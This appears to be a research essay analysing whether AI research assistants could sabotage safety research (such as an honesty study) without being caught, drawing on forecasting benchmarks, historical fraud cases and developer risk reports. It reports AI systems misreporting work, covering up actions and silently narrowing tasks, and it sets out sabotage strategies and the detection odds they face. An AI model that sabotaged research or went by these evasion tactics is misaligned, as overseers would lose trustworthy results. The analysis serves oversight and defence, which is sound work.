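In the running example the method does nothing, so even a good study would find no clear difference. An inconclusive study would still do harm, because it would leave open the possibility of a moderate benefit that a good study would have ruled out. It would do more damage if the method worked, because the developer might drop a useful method. Honest studies often end without a clear answer, so a reviewer with twenty minutes may accept that this one did too, but a reviewer with three hours can check whether the study could ever have given one. Aiming for an inconclusive result therefore best fits the view that trust and review time determine how much skill a saboteur needs.

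A saboteur needs the most knowledge to produce a particular false conclusion. Suppose the developer would adopt the method if the report showed a gain of 5 to 15 percentage points but would distrust a larger one. An error that adds 10 points succeeds if the honest result is zero. If the honest result is a fall of 10 points, the report shows no gain and the developer rejects the method. If the honest result is a gain of 10, the report shows a gain of 20, and the developer distrusts a method it would otherwise have adopted. Most of the researchers who invented Stroop data for Hartgerink made a similar mistake, although the Stroop task is one of the best-known experiments in psychology.

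This aim favours the expertise view, provided that experts can in fact predict results. If they can't, expertise may not be enough.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

The most direct evidence comes from tests in which people or models read about two AI research ideas and predict which performed better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 1,585 such pairs from conference papers for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. At least one idea in each pair was newer than the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1. After they trained that model on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers, it chose correctly 77 per cent of the time. Without the extra training it scored about 52 per cent, and other leading models of the time did little better.

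Experts also found the task hard. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle text) and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority choice was right 48.9 per cent of the time, about the same as chance, while the trained system scored 64.4 per cent on the same pairs. The system's lead is uncertain because it amounts to only seven pairs. The experts spent only nine minutes on each prediction, less than a researcher planning a real project would, though most had published on the topic they were judging.

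The chance score is less simple for the models than for the people, because a model had to pick the right idea whichever one came first. Random answers would be right both times in only 25 per cent of pairs, while a model that guessed but kept to its guess would score 50 per cent. Untrained GPT-4.1 was therefore fairly consistent, but its choices were no better than guesses.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) followed this with 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, 869 of them for testing, and scored models in the same strict way. A small open model got about 20 per cent of the pairs right before training and 77.1 per cent after it, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. But the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, which made the task easier than forecasting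 new work. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, the trained model and GPT-5 both scored about 46 per cent.

A model can also predict well without good reasons. Mule and colleagues trained one version to explain its choices, and it often gave superficial explanations, such as that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. A saboteur with only this ability might guess the honest result correctly but not know which error would reverse it.

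### Predicting the size of an effect

A saboteur that wants a believable false result needs to predict both which idea will do better and by how much, and the first is easier. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. Each model received the program, its current score and the planned change, and predicted the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall in 82 per cent of cases, and the weakest, Kimi K3, in 69 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent if rises and falls were equally common.

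The models were worse at predicting the size of an effect. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large effects, with Opus 5.5 typically predicting about 60 per cent of the actual size. Performance also varied a great deal by task. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on one task and 2 per cent on another.

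Bansal and colleagues asked the models that proposed the changes to improve the score in half the cases and worsen it in the rest. Many changes moved the score the wrong way. This is some evidence that models cannot yet steer results reliably, even when they choose the change themselves. However, the researchers asked for plausible, good-faith ideas, so a model free to do anything might have lowered the score more often.

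*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing earlier experiments from the same project. Assuming that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.61 on the paper's scale, while random variation would give even a perfect forecast an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half the gap between these errors. If the trend continued, models would close 90 per cent of it by about October 2030.

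The same study found that the best model was more efficient than experts at choosing experiments but worse at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. A saboteur with this weakness would have trouble judging how large a false improvement must be to convince a careful reviewer.

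### Predictions in other sciences

Models did better in an early test from neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a set of 200 pairs of abstracts. One abstract in each pair was real, and the other described the same study with a different result. Language models picked the real one 81.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 neuroscience experts and 50 per cent for guessing. Even small models with 7 billion parameters beat the experts.

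BrainBench is easier than a saboteur's task, because the right answer is on the page and the model only has to recognise it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 405 questions from recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some questions were multiple-choice and others asked for a number or an explanation, so there is no single score to expect from guessing. Models answered between 14 and 26 per cent correctly, and experts about 20 per cent.

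Social scientists can predict results to some extent, but knowing the field seems to help little. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was quite informative, although people tended to overestimate effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but experts in a study's own field were no more accurate than other forecasters. GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American survey experiments about as well as pooled human forecasts did, and it also overestimated effects.

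Other researchers have asked people to predict whether a published finding will hold up when someone repeats the study. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled four projects in which experts traded bets on 103 findings, and the market prices were right 73 per cent of the time. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports 73 per cent for a similar market and 68 per cent for structured group discussion, checked against 37 new replications. About half of such findings usually replicate, so guessing would be right about half the time. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such forecasts are far from perfect and that repeating the study is much more informative.

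Automated forecasts of replication have been less dependable. In a competition run by the Center for Open Science, no team beat an uninformative forecast in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third. These forecasters had a published result to judge, but an assistant interfering with a new study may not.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

A saboteur could partly make up for poor predictions by acting only when it was sure of the answer. This works only if it is more accurate when it is more confident. In Sehwag and colleagues' test, experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on results they considered unpredictable and about 80 per cent on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time however predictable they considered the result, so an AI like that would often interfere with the wrong studies.

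Models judged their own predictions better in other tests. On BrainBench, they were more often right when they were more confident. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, where models chose the better of two machine-learning solutions, although the models were right only 61.5 per cent of the time. Models may judge their own predictions better when they choose between two options than when they produce an answer.

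### If AI learns to predict results early

The small trained models are the best evidence that an AI could predict results well even if it is still poor at running projects. Mule and colleagues' model is much smaller than GPT-5, yet it beat GPT-5 at choosing between ideas in the field it was trained on. If developers gave an assistant a similar ability for safety experiments, T would be lower for targeted sabotage and D would stay the same. But the ability seems narrow, and there are few past results to learn from on questions such as whether a new method makes models more honest.

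Sometimes the saboteur needs no insight. If four out of five new training methods make no difference, an AI that always predicts "no effect" is right 80 per cent of the time, and would be right about the honesty study. Tests that compare two ideas remove this advantage, so they may make ordinary studies look harder to predict than they are.

The simple model from the planted-error trials shows how much prediction matters. Against a single typical reviewer, c, the chance that an error leads to the intended false conclusion, had to be above 0.71. Suppose the AI fails whenever it is wrong about the honest result. Then

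c = q × d,

where q is the chance that it predicts the honest result correctly and d is the chance that it then chooses an error with the right effect. If q is 0.82, Opus 5.5's score for direction, d must be above 0.87. If q is 0.69, Kimi K3's score, the AI falls short even if d is 1. These scores come from changes to ordinary machine-learning programs, so q could be quite different for a safety study. But moderately good prediction leaves little room for any other mistake.

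If experts still predict poorly on new questions, targeted sabotage is hard even for them, at least when they must commit to an approach before seeing the results. They can still run the honesty study properly without knowing how it will turn out.

### Looking at the honest results first

A saboteur may not need to predict anything. An assistant that carries out the whole honesty study sees the honest answers before it writes the report, so q in the formula is close to 1 and only d is left.

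Even partial information greatly improves an AI's predictions of which research changes will help. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to rank proposed changes in five research settings by how much they would help. The correlation between its ranking and the true one (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation) rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when it could read records of earlier experiments in the same setting. In one setting they compared 13 models, and the weakest model with the records did slightly better than the strongest without them. A less skilled AI with access to a company's past results may therefore predict better than a more skilled one without it, which supports the view that access and trust matter more than skill.

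Early results from the study itself are a less reliable guide to its outcome. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 11 language models the first fifth of a training run and asked them to forecast the rest. On a scale where 0 is no better than assuming nothing will change and 1 is a perfect forecast, the best model scored 0.66 on smooth curves but only 0.43 on the noisy ones common in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

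However, if the assistant produces the honest results itself, it must first do the study properly, which takes skill D. It then doesn't need to predict the results, but only because it is as good as the researcher it was supposed to fall short of. The objection is strongest when people do most of the study and the assistant sees their results, as it might throughout the pre-automation period.

In that case other people may see the results too. If a colleague has already seen the honest answers, a report that contradicts them is likely to raise questions. Even if nobody has looked, the answers may still be in the records when the reviewer gets three hours with the data. In Shenoy and colleagues' trial, the saboteur knew the true results but the auditors did not, so the auditors could not make this comparison. A developer can reverse this by having a person decide on the analysis in advance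 and see the results before the assistant does. The assistant would then have to predict the answer when deciding whether and how to interfere.

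## Whether later work exposes a false result

Later work can still expose a flaw that the first reviewer missed. A colleague may repeat the experiment, or a later study may build on the result and fail. To stay undetected, an assistant that passes the three-hour review of the honesty study must also avoid exposure until the developer trains its next model. If it interferes with many studies, it must avoid exposure in each one.

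### The odds of escaping every time

Suppose people catch each act of sabotage with chance p, and that catching one act makes no difference to the chance of catching another. The chance that n acts all escape is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 per cent, the chances are:

- one act: 95 per cent
- 20 acts: about 36 per cent
- 60 acts: about 5 per cent.

A review that misses 19 flaws out of 20 would still almost certainly catch a saboteur that had to act 60 times. The saboteur's chance of escaping falls below half at the 14th act. To have an even chance of never being caught, a saboteur that acts once needs a 50 per cent chance of hiding that act. One that acts 20 times needs a 96.6 per cent chance of hiding each act, and one that acts 60 times needs 98.9 per cent.

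However, catches may not be independent. Suppose an AI uses the same trick 60 times, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the reviewers know the trick. If they know it, they catch all 60 acts; otherwise they catch none. There is then a 95 per cent chance that all 60 escape, the same as for a single act. Reviewers still catch three acts on average, as they would if catches were independent. Real cases probably fall between this one and full independence.

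Fewer sabotaged studies survive if catching one leads reviewers to search for others. If an AI sabotages 20 studies and nobody follows up the catches, reviewers find one on average and 19 survive. If any catch leads to a search that finds the rest, all 20 survive 36 per cent of the time and none survive otherwise, so about seven survive on average.

But if reviewers take nine out of ten caught flaws for honest mistakes, the chance that an act leads to a search falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. An AI could then commit 60 acts with a 74 per cent chance of never setting off a search. Reviewers would correct about three of the flaws and leave the other 57 in place.

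A saboteur that needs only one decisive false result avoids most of this risk, because it has to escape detection only once. It can therefore be far less reliable at hiding its work. The developer will presumably check a decisive study more closely, but it would have to catch about 64 per cent of such flaws before this saboteur was as likely to be caught as one that acts 20 times with a 5 per cent chance of detection each time. The saboteur needs less skill only at concealment, though. It must choose the right study and the right error on its one attempt, whereas an AI that is merely trying to slow research down can succeed even if many of its acts are wasted.

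### Schön, Stapel and Fujii

Some scientists have deceived their colleagues dozens of times before anyone stopped them. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported spectacular results with organic materials in *Science* and *Nature*. In 2001 he co-authored a new paper about every eight days. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the results, but this did not expose him. In April 2002 two researchers preparing a patent noticed that he had used the same data twice. Physicists elsewhere then found identical random noise in the graphs of supposedly different experiments.

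*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) gives the findings of a committee that Bell Labs asked to examine the work. The committee considered 24 allegations about 25 papers and found misconduct in 16 of the 24. The disputed work dated from 1998 to 2001, so the deception lasted about four years. According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*, managers had known of some problems since the autumn of 2001 but for several months blamed them on sloppiness and poor record-keeping.

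Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, invented data for at least seven years. Three junior researchers in his department reported him in 2011, and investigators eventually found fraud in 55 of his publications. Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists* describes a professor who had grounds to suspect Stapel before then and asked a senior colleague in the United States what to do. The colleague told him he need not feel obliged to report it.

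The fraud of Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, lasted longest. He published for about two decades, and in 2012 an inquiry by Japan's society of anaesthetists concluded that he had fabricated 172 papers. In 2000, three other anaesthetists had published a letter pointing out that his results were suspiciously neat. Little happened until 2012, when another anaesthetist, John Carlisle, showed statistically that the figures in Fujii's trials were far too regular to have arisen by chance.

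If each of Fujii's fabricated papers had carried an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing him, he would have had about one chance in 7,000 of getting through all 172. He would have had even odds if the chance per paper were about 0.4 per cent. We would expect the most prolific fraudster on record to have been lucky. Still, the chance of a paper leading to exposure was probably well below 5 per cent, because even people who noticed something odd usually did not pursue it.

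All three men were trained researchers, which fits the view that lasting deception takes expertise. But the flaws that exposed Schön and Fujii were not especially subtle. Schön reused data, and some readers thought Fujii's numbers looked too good 12 years before he was exposed. They had enough skill to produce results that others in their fields found believable, and after that their colleagues' trust seems to have protected them more than any care they took to hide the fraud.

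### How long false papers stand

Retractions give a broader picture than famous cases. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, examined 2,047 retracted papers. On average, journals retracted a paper 33 months after publication. The average was 26 months for papers with honest errors and 47 months for papers with fabricated or falsified data.

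Fraud may take longer to expose because its authors hide it better, or because it is harder to prove. A few prolific authors also raise the average. Papers by authors with more than five retractions stood for 52 months on average, compared with 28 months for all the others. Among fraudulent papers that lasted at least five years, only 25 out of 241 came from authors with a single retraction. In 2011, journals retracted 69 papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt and his associates, which had stood for between six months and more than 12 years. Evidently, many old frauds are found only because someone catches the author for something else and then checks the author's other papers. An author with just one false paper might never prompt that search.

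Most studies of single fields find that papers take longer to retract for misconduct than for error. *Comprehensive analysis of retracted journal articles in the field of veterinary medicine* found a median delay of 273 days for errors and 927 for research misconduct. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found a smaller gap, with delays of 13 months for data errors and 18 for misconduct. Delays in rheumatology had not become clearly shorter since 2000, and 18 per cent of the retracted papers had taken more than five years to be retracted.

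Nursing is an exception to the pattern of misconduct taking longer to retract than honest error. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* gives an average time to retraction of 1.4 years for misconduct and 2.3 years for honest error. Misconduct was faster because publishers retracted papers in bulk in 2023, mostly ones published the year before.

These delays overstate how long it takes to find a flaw, since they include the time a journal spends investigating. But they leave out false papers that nobody has exposed, and there may be many. Between 1973 and 2011, journals retracted only about one article in 24,000 for fraud. Steen and colleagues cite a survey of 125 authors in a major medical journal, five of whom had found fraudulent data in one of their own articles after publication. If even one article in 1,000 were fraudulent, journals would have retracted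 about 4 per cent of the fraudulent ones.

An AI developer would also have less time than a journal. *Continued use of retracted papers* covers more than 7,700 retractions in biomedicine, 55 per cent of which came within two years of publication. Suppose the honesty study is false, later work would expose half of such results within two years, and any result not yet exposed has the same chance of being exposed each month. If the developer trains its next model three months after the review, the chance that somebody exposes the flaw in time is only about 8 per cent. If AI made the checking ten times faster, those three months would be equivalent to 30, and the chance would rise to 58 per cent. The speed of later checking relative to the speed of decisions therefore matters as much as whether the flaw is eventually exposed.

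### Who exposes fraud

*Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science*, a 2012 review of known fraud cases, found that most of them came to light through whistleblowers with inside information, rather than through somebody repeating the experiment. National Geographic's *Why a new case of misconduct in psychology heralds interesting times* says the same of three big frauds in psychology, by Stapel, Marc Hauser and Karen Ruggiero. A fourth psychologist, Dirk Smeesters, was instead caught by an outsider who examined his data and judged one paper too good to be true.

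Replication often shows that a result is wrong without showing why. One well-known study, using data from an insurance company, concluded that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. The US tax agency and at least one large insurer adopted the idea. The Conversation's *Exposure of faked dishonesty study makes me proud* recounts that many teams failed to replicate the original studies years before anyone raised the possibility of fraud. A check of the data eventually showed that somebody had fabricated it. The article presents this as a success for science, since researchers already knew that the result didn't hold. That is fair if the aim is to correct the record, but organisations had already acted on the result, so the flaw went undetected by the definition used here.

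Insiders exposed three of the seven cases described here (Schön, Stapel, Fujii, Hauser, Ruggiero, Smeesters and the insurance study), and data checks exposed the other four. Failed replications added to doubts about some cases but did not establish fraud in any. Seven famous cases are not a representative sample, though, and fields differ in how often researchers repeat experiments. *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* calls for efficient and unbiased ways to replicate results because correction doesn't always happen by default.

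Data checks are probably the easiest of these methods to apply to AI. Schön kept no laboratory notebooks and had erased his raw data, and his main co-authors had never watched him take measurements. A developer can keep a full record of what an AI assistant ran and the results, and can have someone else rerun the code. It is harder to replace insiders who notice something wrong. Stapel's junior colleagues worked closely enough with him to become suspicious, but an AI assistant may work most closely with other copies of the same model.

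### Empirical and conceptual safety research

How far this record applies to AI safety depends on the kind of research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For some research, they only need to check whether a number improved, such as a model's test score. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was done well, whether an explanation fits the data, and what the explanation predicts. In conceptual research, they can't check an idea with mathematics or test it before they have to judge it, so they have to think and argue about it.

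These categories depend on how people can check an idea, not on how hard it was to come up with. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. He does count philosophy and most attempts to predict the distant future, where experts have long disagreed without settling much.

Carlsmith thinks much of safety research is normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about people's ability to check it. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and they can repeat experiments quickly because the experiments run on computers. He is less hopeful about work on possible threats, overall strategy and safety cases, which he considers closer to philosophy.

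The honesty study involves an empirical question about whether the training method raised the share of honest answers, and a largely conceptual question about what those answers imply about the model's honesty elsewhere.

This difference affects the skill threshold. In the simple model from the planted-error trials, sabotage succeeded with chance c × m, where c is the chance that an error leads to the intended false conclusion and m is the chance that the reviewer misses it. Let v be the chance that the error then survives later checks until people rely on the result. Sabotage now passes the threshold only if

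c × m × v > 1/2.

With a single typical medical reviewer, m is about 0.7. If a colleague then reruns the honesty study and catches half of the remaining errors, v is 0.5, and the product is at most 0.35, even if c is 1. To succeed more often than not, the AI would have to choose an error that a rerun is unlikely to reveal, so it would need to understand how its colleagues check their work. T is therefore likely to be close to D for empirical research that people actually repeat.

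For the conceptual question, there may be nothing to rerun. If v is close to 1, c still only has to be above 0.71, the threshold from the first review, no matter how many other researchers later read the report and agree with it. So on Carlsmith's picture, an AI of middling skill is more dangerous when it interprets evidence than when it gathers it.

Carlsmith himself points out that science has not generally had to withstand much deliberate sabotage, so its good record may not carry over. Fraud is the part of that record closest to sabotage, and later work on fraudulent results was slow and often failed to reach the right explanation. But Schön's experiments were hard to repeat, and a laboratory that failed could blame its own materials. A developer that reruns an AI experiment with the same code and data has fewer such excuses. The frauds therefore seem a better guide to research that nobody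 repeats than to AI experiments that people routinely rerun.

The gap between empirical and conceptual work might also narrow. Carlsmith suggests using empirical research to improve how people judge ideas they cannot test. For example, researchers could run a planted-error trial in which they put subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI help lets those people do better. If the help worked, it would lower m and so raise the threshold, even where v stayed close to 1.

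### When correction comes too late

Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI are more pessimistic. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they accept that science usually corrects its mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then relativity made them give it up. Individual judgement was poor, but people kept building on ideas and discarding the ones that failed. This process works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

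Some researchers argue that alignment research has no safe way to test its results directly. To find out whether a powerful model is safe, a developer would have to release it into situations where it could do serious harm. If the developer released it because of an over-optimistic assessment, the mistake might be discovered through a catastrophe.

Charlie Griffin, also of UK AISI, develops the point in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), arguing that it is often hard to get feedback that is both direct and safe. Giving a new drug to patients shows what it does to them but may kill them, and a safer test in a petri dish may not predict the effect on patients. Research that makes AI more productive has reasonable intermediate tests. For example, a developer could have a model trade stocks with pretend money and then with real money, risking only a financial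 loss. Griffin doubts that alignment has intermediate tests as good as these.

Suppose an assistant falsely reports that a training method makes models faster. The developer can try the method on a small model, see no gain and drop it, so a saboteur would need enough skill to distort that trial's result as well. If the false report is about honesty, the developer can still run a trial on a small model, but it may not show how a much more capable model would behave. The developer may learn what it most wants to know only after release. In the simple model, v is then close to 1 for the final judgement about safety, even if everybody learns the truth a year later, and only checks made before release can raise the threshold.

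Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that empirical work is as easy to separate as Carlsmith's categories might suggest. An AI agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to read an ambiguous response. A person who reruns the code repeats those decisions. Later research can even spread a flaw, as when an agent devises a poor measure of honesty and other studies then try to improve models' scores on it. For these parts of an experiment, T could be well below D even though the work as a whole looks empirical.

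Their argument about accidental errors partly applies to sabotage, because when a safety test is missing, a planted error goes uncorrected just as an accidental one does. But the argument gives no reason to think that an unskilled AI could plant the right error, so it is relevant to v but not to c.

Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly a conceptual project and that a developer may get no second chance if one is badly wrong. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI as good as the best human safety researchers mainly by doing more of their current empirical work. Bowkis and colleagues think that even this work depends on hard judgements about what the tests imply. Griffin suggests that the disagreement may depend on whether lessons from today's models will apply to superhuman ones, and whether models will improve gradually or in jumps. If progress is gradual, developers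 can test their methods fairly safely on each model before using them on the next.

The optimists' case is stronger for pre-automation AI. Bowkis and colleagues say that researchers can still test their methods reliably on models weaker than humans, where the risk is low and misbehaviour is often easy to spot. Researchers may therefore discover a false result about such a model before it does much harm. The greater danger is that people will still rely on the result as evidence about later models, when a mistake could do more harm because the models are more capable.

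## Whether AI systems reach the threshold before they can replace researchers

An AI that can't yet replace researchers could deliberately produce false results that outlast it, but only if it becomes able to sabotage research undetected before it can do the research well. Whether this happens depends on the order in which AI acquires its abilities, which may be quite different from the order in which people acquire theirs.

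### Uneven skills

Judging general ability from one or two pieces of work, as we tend to do with people, is unreliable with AI. Human researchers learn their skills together, so someone who can find a subtle fault in a colleague's experiment can usually also plan an experiment, keep it going for months and recognise an important result. An AI model may know more than any of its reviewers and still fail at a long project, or finish it without noticing which result matters.

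In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2, a new Anthropic model, to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. There were no public instructions as far as he could tell, but the model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six playable games on its first try. Mollick thinks it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He finds these gaps harder to describe now because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

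The blogger Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. That could make it better at getting poor work past AI reviewers than past human ones.

An average score doesn't show such differences. The table gives the chance that each of two imaginary systems gets a given judgement or task right. A system must know what a study's conclusion depends on, whether it is spoiling one part undetected or doing the whole study well. To spoil a part undetected, it must also predict what the reviewer will notice. Doing the whole study well also requires staying on course for months and choosing the right things to measure.

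| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the conclusion depends on | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Foreseeing what a reviewer will notice | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Staying on course for months | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Choosing what to measure | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average of the four | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Spoiling one part undetected | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Doing the whole study well | 0.11 | 0.22 |

If the abilities are independent, we can multiply them to get the last two rows. Only A is past the skill threshold. A developer that compared A and B by their averages would see almost no difference, and one that compared them by their success at research would worry about B instead of A, because B is twice as likely to do the study well.

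Real models' scores for general ability and research ability can also diverge. Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release. In a close reading of the company's August 2026 risk report, thezvi notes that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of ability, or about a month of progress. Yet it scores 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 per cent for the older Mythos Preview. If a general index can miss that much improvement in research ability, it could also miss an improvement in the ability to mislead reviewers.

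### Abilities that would have to come early

For an AI to be able to sabotage research undetected before it can replace researchers, it would have to learn to judge individual studies and their reviewers well, and to work reliably for a few hours at a time, before it could choose a worthwhile project and complete it. It would also have to predict a study's honest results well, unless it saw them first.

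Some evidence suggests that the ability to choose projects is lagging. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures research taste in AI safety, roughly a sense of which work is worth doing. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that scores decline over time if you remove a shortcut from the test, and that OpenAI's models in particular have fallen below chance. He suggests that the models may just have a different research philosophy from the people who wrote the answers. That is plausible, since a model with no opinion should score near chance. Either way, a model that chooses projects badly could still sabotage a project that somebody else chose.

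Developers also hand research over one part at a time. Suppose an AI matches human researchers at data analysis a year before it matches them at designing experiments. People will let it analyze data during that year, and will probably check its work less and less. Even if sabotaging an analysis takes as much skill as doing one, the AI will have that skill while people still run the study. So an AI might be able to sabotage research before it can replace researchers, even if the expertise view is right about each kind of work separately. The AI would still need to understand enough of the rest of the study to know what its part could change.

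However, an AI may need some abilities for sabotage that it does not need for research. In its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed the model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, to keep secrets, and to act carefully and decisively. Unlike a dishonest scientist, who can plan in private, a model does much of its planning in written reasoning that its developer can read.

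In February Anthropic said it expected Claude Opus 4.6 to be much worse at planning sabotage than at most other complex tasks. It argued that the model could do little step-by-step thinking without writing it down, and could not openly learn by trial and error how to sabotage research, as it could with ordinary work. If that remains true of later models, AI might be able to replace researchers before it could deceive them. But written reasoning is a safeguard only where a person or another system monitors it, and Anthropic acknowledges that this does not always happen in real use.

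### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested how close models are to doing its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks. These covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research. Each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

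The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the models' work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that 65 per cent does not mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements.

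The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra mistakenly set such a tight limit on the length of other models' responses that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then falsely reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, and Epoch's researchers caught the error. Failing to identify what a result depends on would also hamper a saboteur.

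In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the two newest. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 82 per cent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's general index. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

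Epoch did not test sabotage, but some of these weaknesses would make sabotage harder. A model that cannot tell when a person's work is better than its own will probably misjudge what an expert reviewer would object to. If it did the whole honesty study alone, the study would probably have enough ordinary faults to make a careful reviewer distrust it. On this evidence, current systems are below T for a whole study under careful review. The evidence that they are below T is weaker for data analysis within a human project, because the models are much closer to the standard there. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart in one try, so Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test and now partly automates that step.

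A test at Carnegie Mellon University used harder problems. Inc. Russia reports that nine AI systems each tackled 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, with powerful computers and no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set for its problem, and about 114 failed a research integrity check. The most common failure was describing work the system had not done. Some systems also reported figures that contradicted their own records, and in 21 cases a system narrowed the task without saying so.

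GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity check. It also judged the papers, so it may have favoured its own. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. Still, a figure that contradicts the records is a fairly objective fault. These systems can evidently produce misleading papers, as Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist did in 2025, but comparing the papers with the records would expose many of the false statements.

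### Anthropic's judgement through 2026

Anthropic has published several assessments of the harm its models could do if they tried, including by sabotaging research. The company has unusually good access to the evidence. In February it rated the risk from sabotage as "very low but not negligible", partly because it thought Opus 4.6 could not carry out complex long-term plans without people noticing.

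One reason was that the model still made elementary mistakes, such as miscalculating dates, ignoring tools it had and deleting files by accident. Anthropic took these as indirect evidence that it could not reliably hide a harmful goal across a large number of tests. When tested on completing a hidden second task while monitored, the model succeeded 18 per cent of the time, but Anthropic did not consider this strong evidence because it had no human scores for comparison. The argument from elementary mistakes may soon weaken if Mollick is right that the newest models' weaknesses are no longer simple errors, because developers will have fewer such mistakes to cite even if the models are still poor researchers.

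METR reviewed Anthropic's separate sabotage report on the same model and agreed with the overall rating, but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly disagreed about Anthropic's tests for harmful goals, which might be less sensitive than they seemed if the model could tell it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, so it thought there might be more.

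By April, Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview take improper actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions of the model had in rare cases covered up what they did. Anthropic still rated the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. Anthropic (2026) first called the alignment risk of Mythos 5 "low" in a summary, then corrected this to "very low" in June to match the detailed assessment.

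In August, Anthropic raised the risk rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. According to thezvi, the company's individual arguments still supported a very low risk, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. The new rating therefore does not mean that Anthropic had found a model able to sabotage research undetected.

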